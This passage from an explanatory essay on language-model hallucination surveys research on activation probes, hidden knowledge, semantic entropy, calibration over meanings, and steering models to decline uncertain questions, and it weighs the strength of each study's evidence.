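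Associated hallucinations are more common for well-known people. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most popular subjects, associated hallucinations rose to 14%. A probe should therefore be better at catching an invented birthday for a little-known person than a wrong birthplace for a president.

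An associated hallucination is weak evidence of missing concepts, because a model that places Obama in Chicago has learned something about both. But it gives some support to the argument in *Language Without Propositions* that models lack a representation of truth. If the strongest signals in a model track recall, a false claim the model recalls easily will produce much the same signals as a true one. The Gemma probe also gives the argument some support, because its line between true and false moved with the conversation.

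### Right answers that a model does not give

A model may also hold the right answer and give a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows the answer to a question by how it ranks the possible answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it will generate the answer, or generate "True" when shown the answer. They can also come from a probe on its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe gives a higher average K than any method based on the output, by more than chance would explain.

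In one example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine of the same name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of calling each answer true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. "BMW" looks like an associated hallucination, so a probe can sometimes detect one.

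Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based method, which is equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

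This conflicts less with the results for Obama's birthplace than it seems to. Cheang and colleagues read the activations before the model had produced an answer, while Gekhman and colleagues read them after showing the model a possible answer. People often recognise a name they could not recall. Similarly, a model's activations might give no sign that "Chicago" is wrong before the model says it, but the model might still respond differently to "Honolulu" when it reads it.

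Ranking an answer first does not amount to knowing it, though. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, so a program that accepted answers above 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 questions with labelled answers, so it may combine information that the model itself never combines. When the researchers used the probe to pick from the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

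*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues more generally that a successful probe does not show that activations contain information missing from the output, unless researchers compare it with a method that combines several kinds of information from the output. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with each output-based method separately, so combining those methods might narrow the probe's advantage.

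Hidden knowledge is good evidence for the defenders when the model has learned the fact. It cannot explain a model's answer about a birthday that never appeared in the training text, because the model would have no basis for ranking any date first.

### Comparing the meanings of repeated answers

Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see its activations, but they can ask the same question several times. The three birthdays for Kalai are a warning in themselves. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024 for detecting confabulations, turns this into a number. A program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

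H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. H is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes a trivia question whose answer is the actor John Astin. Gemma 3 27B answered correctly when it always chose the most probable token, but with random sampling it sometimes named Ted Cassidy. If seven of ten sampled answers meant Astin and three meant Cassidy, the entropy would be H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or about 0.88. If a model was asked for someone's birthday and gave ten different dates, H would be 3.32. Counting each wording separately would also give 3.32 for the actor question if all ten answers were worded differently, so the model would appear equally unsure about both questions. Grouping answers by meaning avoids this. A high value shows that the model is unsure, but its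 most probable answer may still be correct, as Gemma's was.

The spread of answers is a useful warning only if it matches how often the model is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. It measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers that fell in the largest group, which would be 70% for John Astin. A model is calibrated over meanings if its most common answer is right about 70% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Base models mostly met this standard on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence.

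This is surprising, because pre-training only rewards predicting the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it much as one can explain why pre-training pushes δ towards zero. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its training penalty by lowering the probability of every wording of its most probable answer. To do so, it would need to register how likely it is to answer "Paris" before it has settled on a wording, such as "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If a model can easily learn to do that, pre-training should already have made the improvement. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. For the other steps, they proved only weaker claims.

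Calibration also failed in the experiments where the theory predicts it should. Models lost calibration when they reasoned in writing before answering, presumably because they could not predict at the start where the reasoning would lead. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning disturbed calibration too, which matters for users because chatbots have usually had such training.

If the explanation is right, a base model's predictions cover an answer as a whole, however it is worded. This is modest evidence that concepts are stable across wordings, though the model only has to predict its own answer, not the correct one.

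A model can be perfectly calibrated and still fabricate. For example, when asked for a person's birthday, it might give every possible date with equal probability. Each reply would still state a single date without reservation, so the uncertainty would show only in the spread of answers.

Comparing repeated answers also fails to detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *DECK* (2026) examined questions that a model could not answer, such as those about events after its training, but to which it kept giving the same confident fabrication. The answers agreed with each other and had high probabilities, so neither agreement nor probability exposed the error. A second model acting as a judge also failed, because it had the same gap in its knowledge. A probe on a middle layer of Llama 3 8B found a weak signal where all three methods had failed. Associated hallucinations probably pose a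 similar problem, since Cheang and colleagues found that models concentrate their probability on one answer when producing them.

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four benchmarks and found that their link with hallucination varied widely between models and settings and was often weak. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), measures based on how uncertain a model's wording sounds were the worst at detecting confabulations, because a confabulated answer contains no uncertain wording. Among the measures of uncertainty, those based on activations did best.

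### A signal that does not reach the answer

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, argue that models generally detect their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. They used 500 factual questions that models mostly answered correctly, 2,000 impossible ones with missing information or false premises, and a set of hard questions on which accuracy was only 20–30%. In each layer they computed the direction that leads from the average activations for factual questions, μ_F, to the average for uncertain ones, μ_U:

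b = (μ_U − μ_F) / ‖μ_U − μ_F‖

In the later layers, the two averages were far apart, but small changes along this direction hardly affected the model's output. Ruscio and Thompson infer that the model stores its uncertainty in a part of the activations that barely affects the last step of the computation.

They then built the missing connection themselves. They trained a classifier to recognise uncertain questions from a middle layer, and added its verdict to the model's score for a word such as "unsure":

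new score = old score + γ · P(uncertain)

Before this change, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B declined none of the uncertain questions. Afterwards they declined 100% and 99.75% of them.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. If γ is large enough, any classifier that answers "uncertain" will make the model write "unsure". The rates cover only the uncertain questions, so they don't measure how often the same connection would make a model decline questions it can answer. The classifier might also have learned to distinguish the questions by style, because the factual ones came from Gemini and Claude and the hard ones from two existing benchmarks. A stricter test would use the same wording for both kinds of question, such as asking for Einstein's birthday and then a stranger's.

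Other results in the paper are also weaker than its summary suggests. The paper claims that uncertain inputs spread over two to three times as many dimensions as factual ones, but the ratios for three of the language models are only 1.3 to 1.6. Large changes along the direction *b* in the late layers altered Llama's most probable token in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for a random direction. In Qwen the figures were 16% and 15%.

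Both models in the experiment were base models, which have had no training in declining to answer, so it is no surprise that they never declined. Haiku and the Gemma chatbots had this training, and their features for unknown names did affect their answers. Whether detecting an unknown name changes a model's answer seems to depend on how the company fine-tunes the model, as one would expect if the usual tests reward guessing, which Kalai and colleagues argue they do.

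In a later version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson test the narrower question of whether a model's middle layers already favour the first token of the right answer when the model gets a fact wrong. In eight models, all three methods of reading the activations agreed that this happened in only 10–16% of the failures. In most models, raising the right token's final score to the level typical of successes corrected the first token in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. So models sometimes have knowledge that doesn't reach the output, but this explains only a minority of these errors, at least by this strict standard.

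A model's probabilities can also reflect uncertainty that its words don't. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found that, on reasoning tasks, uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions most clearly at the final layer, although a similar pattern appeared several layers earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the signal fading before the final layer. But the program that picks the next token passes on only the token, so if it draws 15 June from several dates with nearly equal probabilities, the user sees only 15 June.

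### More facts or a better sense of their limits

Most of these studies looked inside models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Ruscio and Thompson measured activations in one with 32 billion, and Nakkiran and colleagues tested the answers of models with up to 70 billion. Larger models know more, so they fabricate less even if they are no better at recognising what they don't know. *Position*, a 2026 paper on hallucination and trust, argues that this greater knowledge accounts for most of the recent progress on simple factual questions. It reports that the leading models still hallucinate on such questions without a search engine or other tools. It also conjectures that models may never perfectly separate their true answers from their errors, in which case removing every hallucination would mean withholding some correct answers.

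The paper's solution is for models to say how sure they are. The model that was 60% sure of each of 100 answers could then give them all and add that it is only fairly sure of each, instead of declining them all or stating 40 falsehoods as facts. The user would still get the 60 correct answers. The model would not need to know which answers are wrong, as long as its 60% estimate was accurate. Base models often have this kind of calibration before fine-tuning disturbs it.
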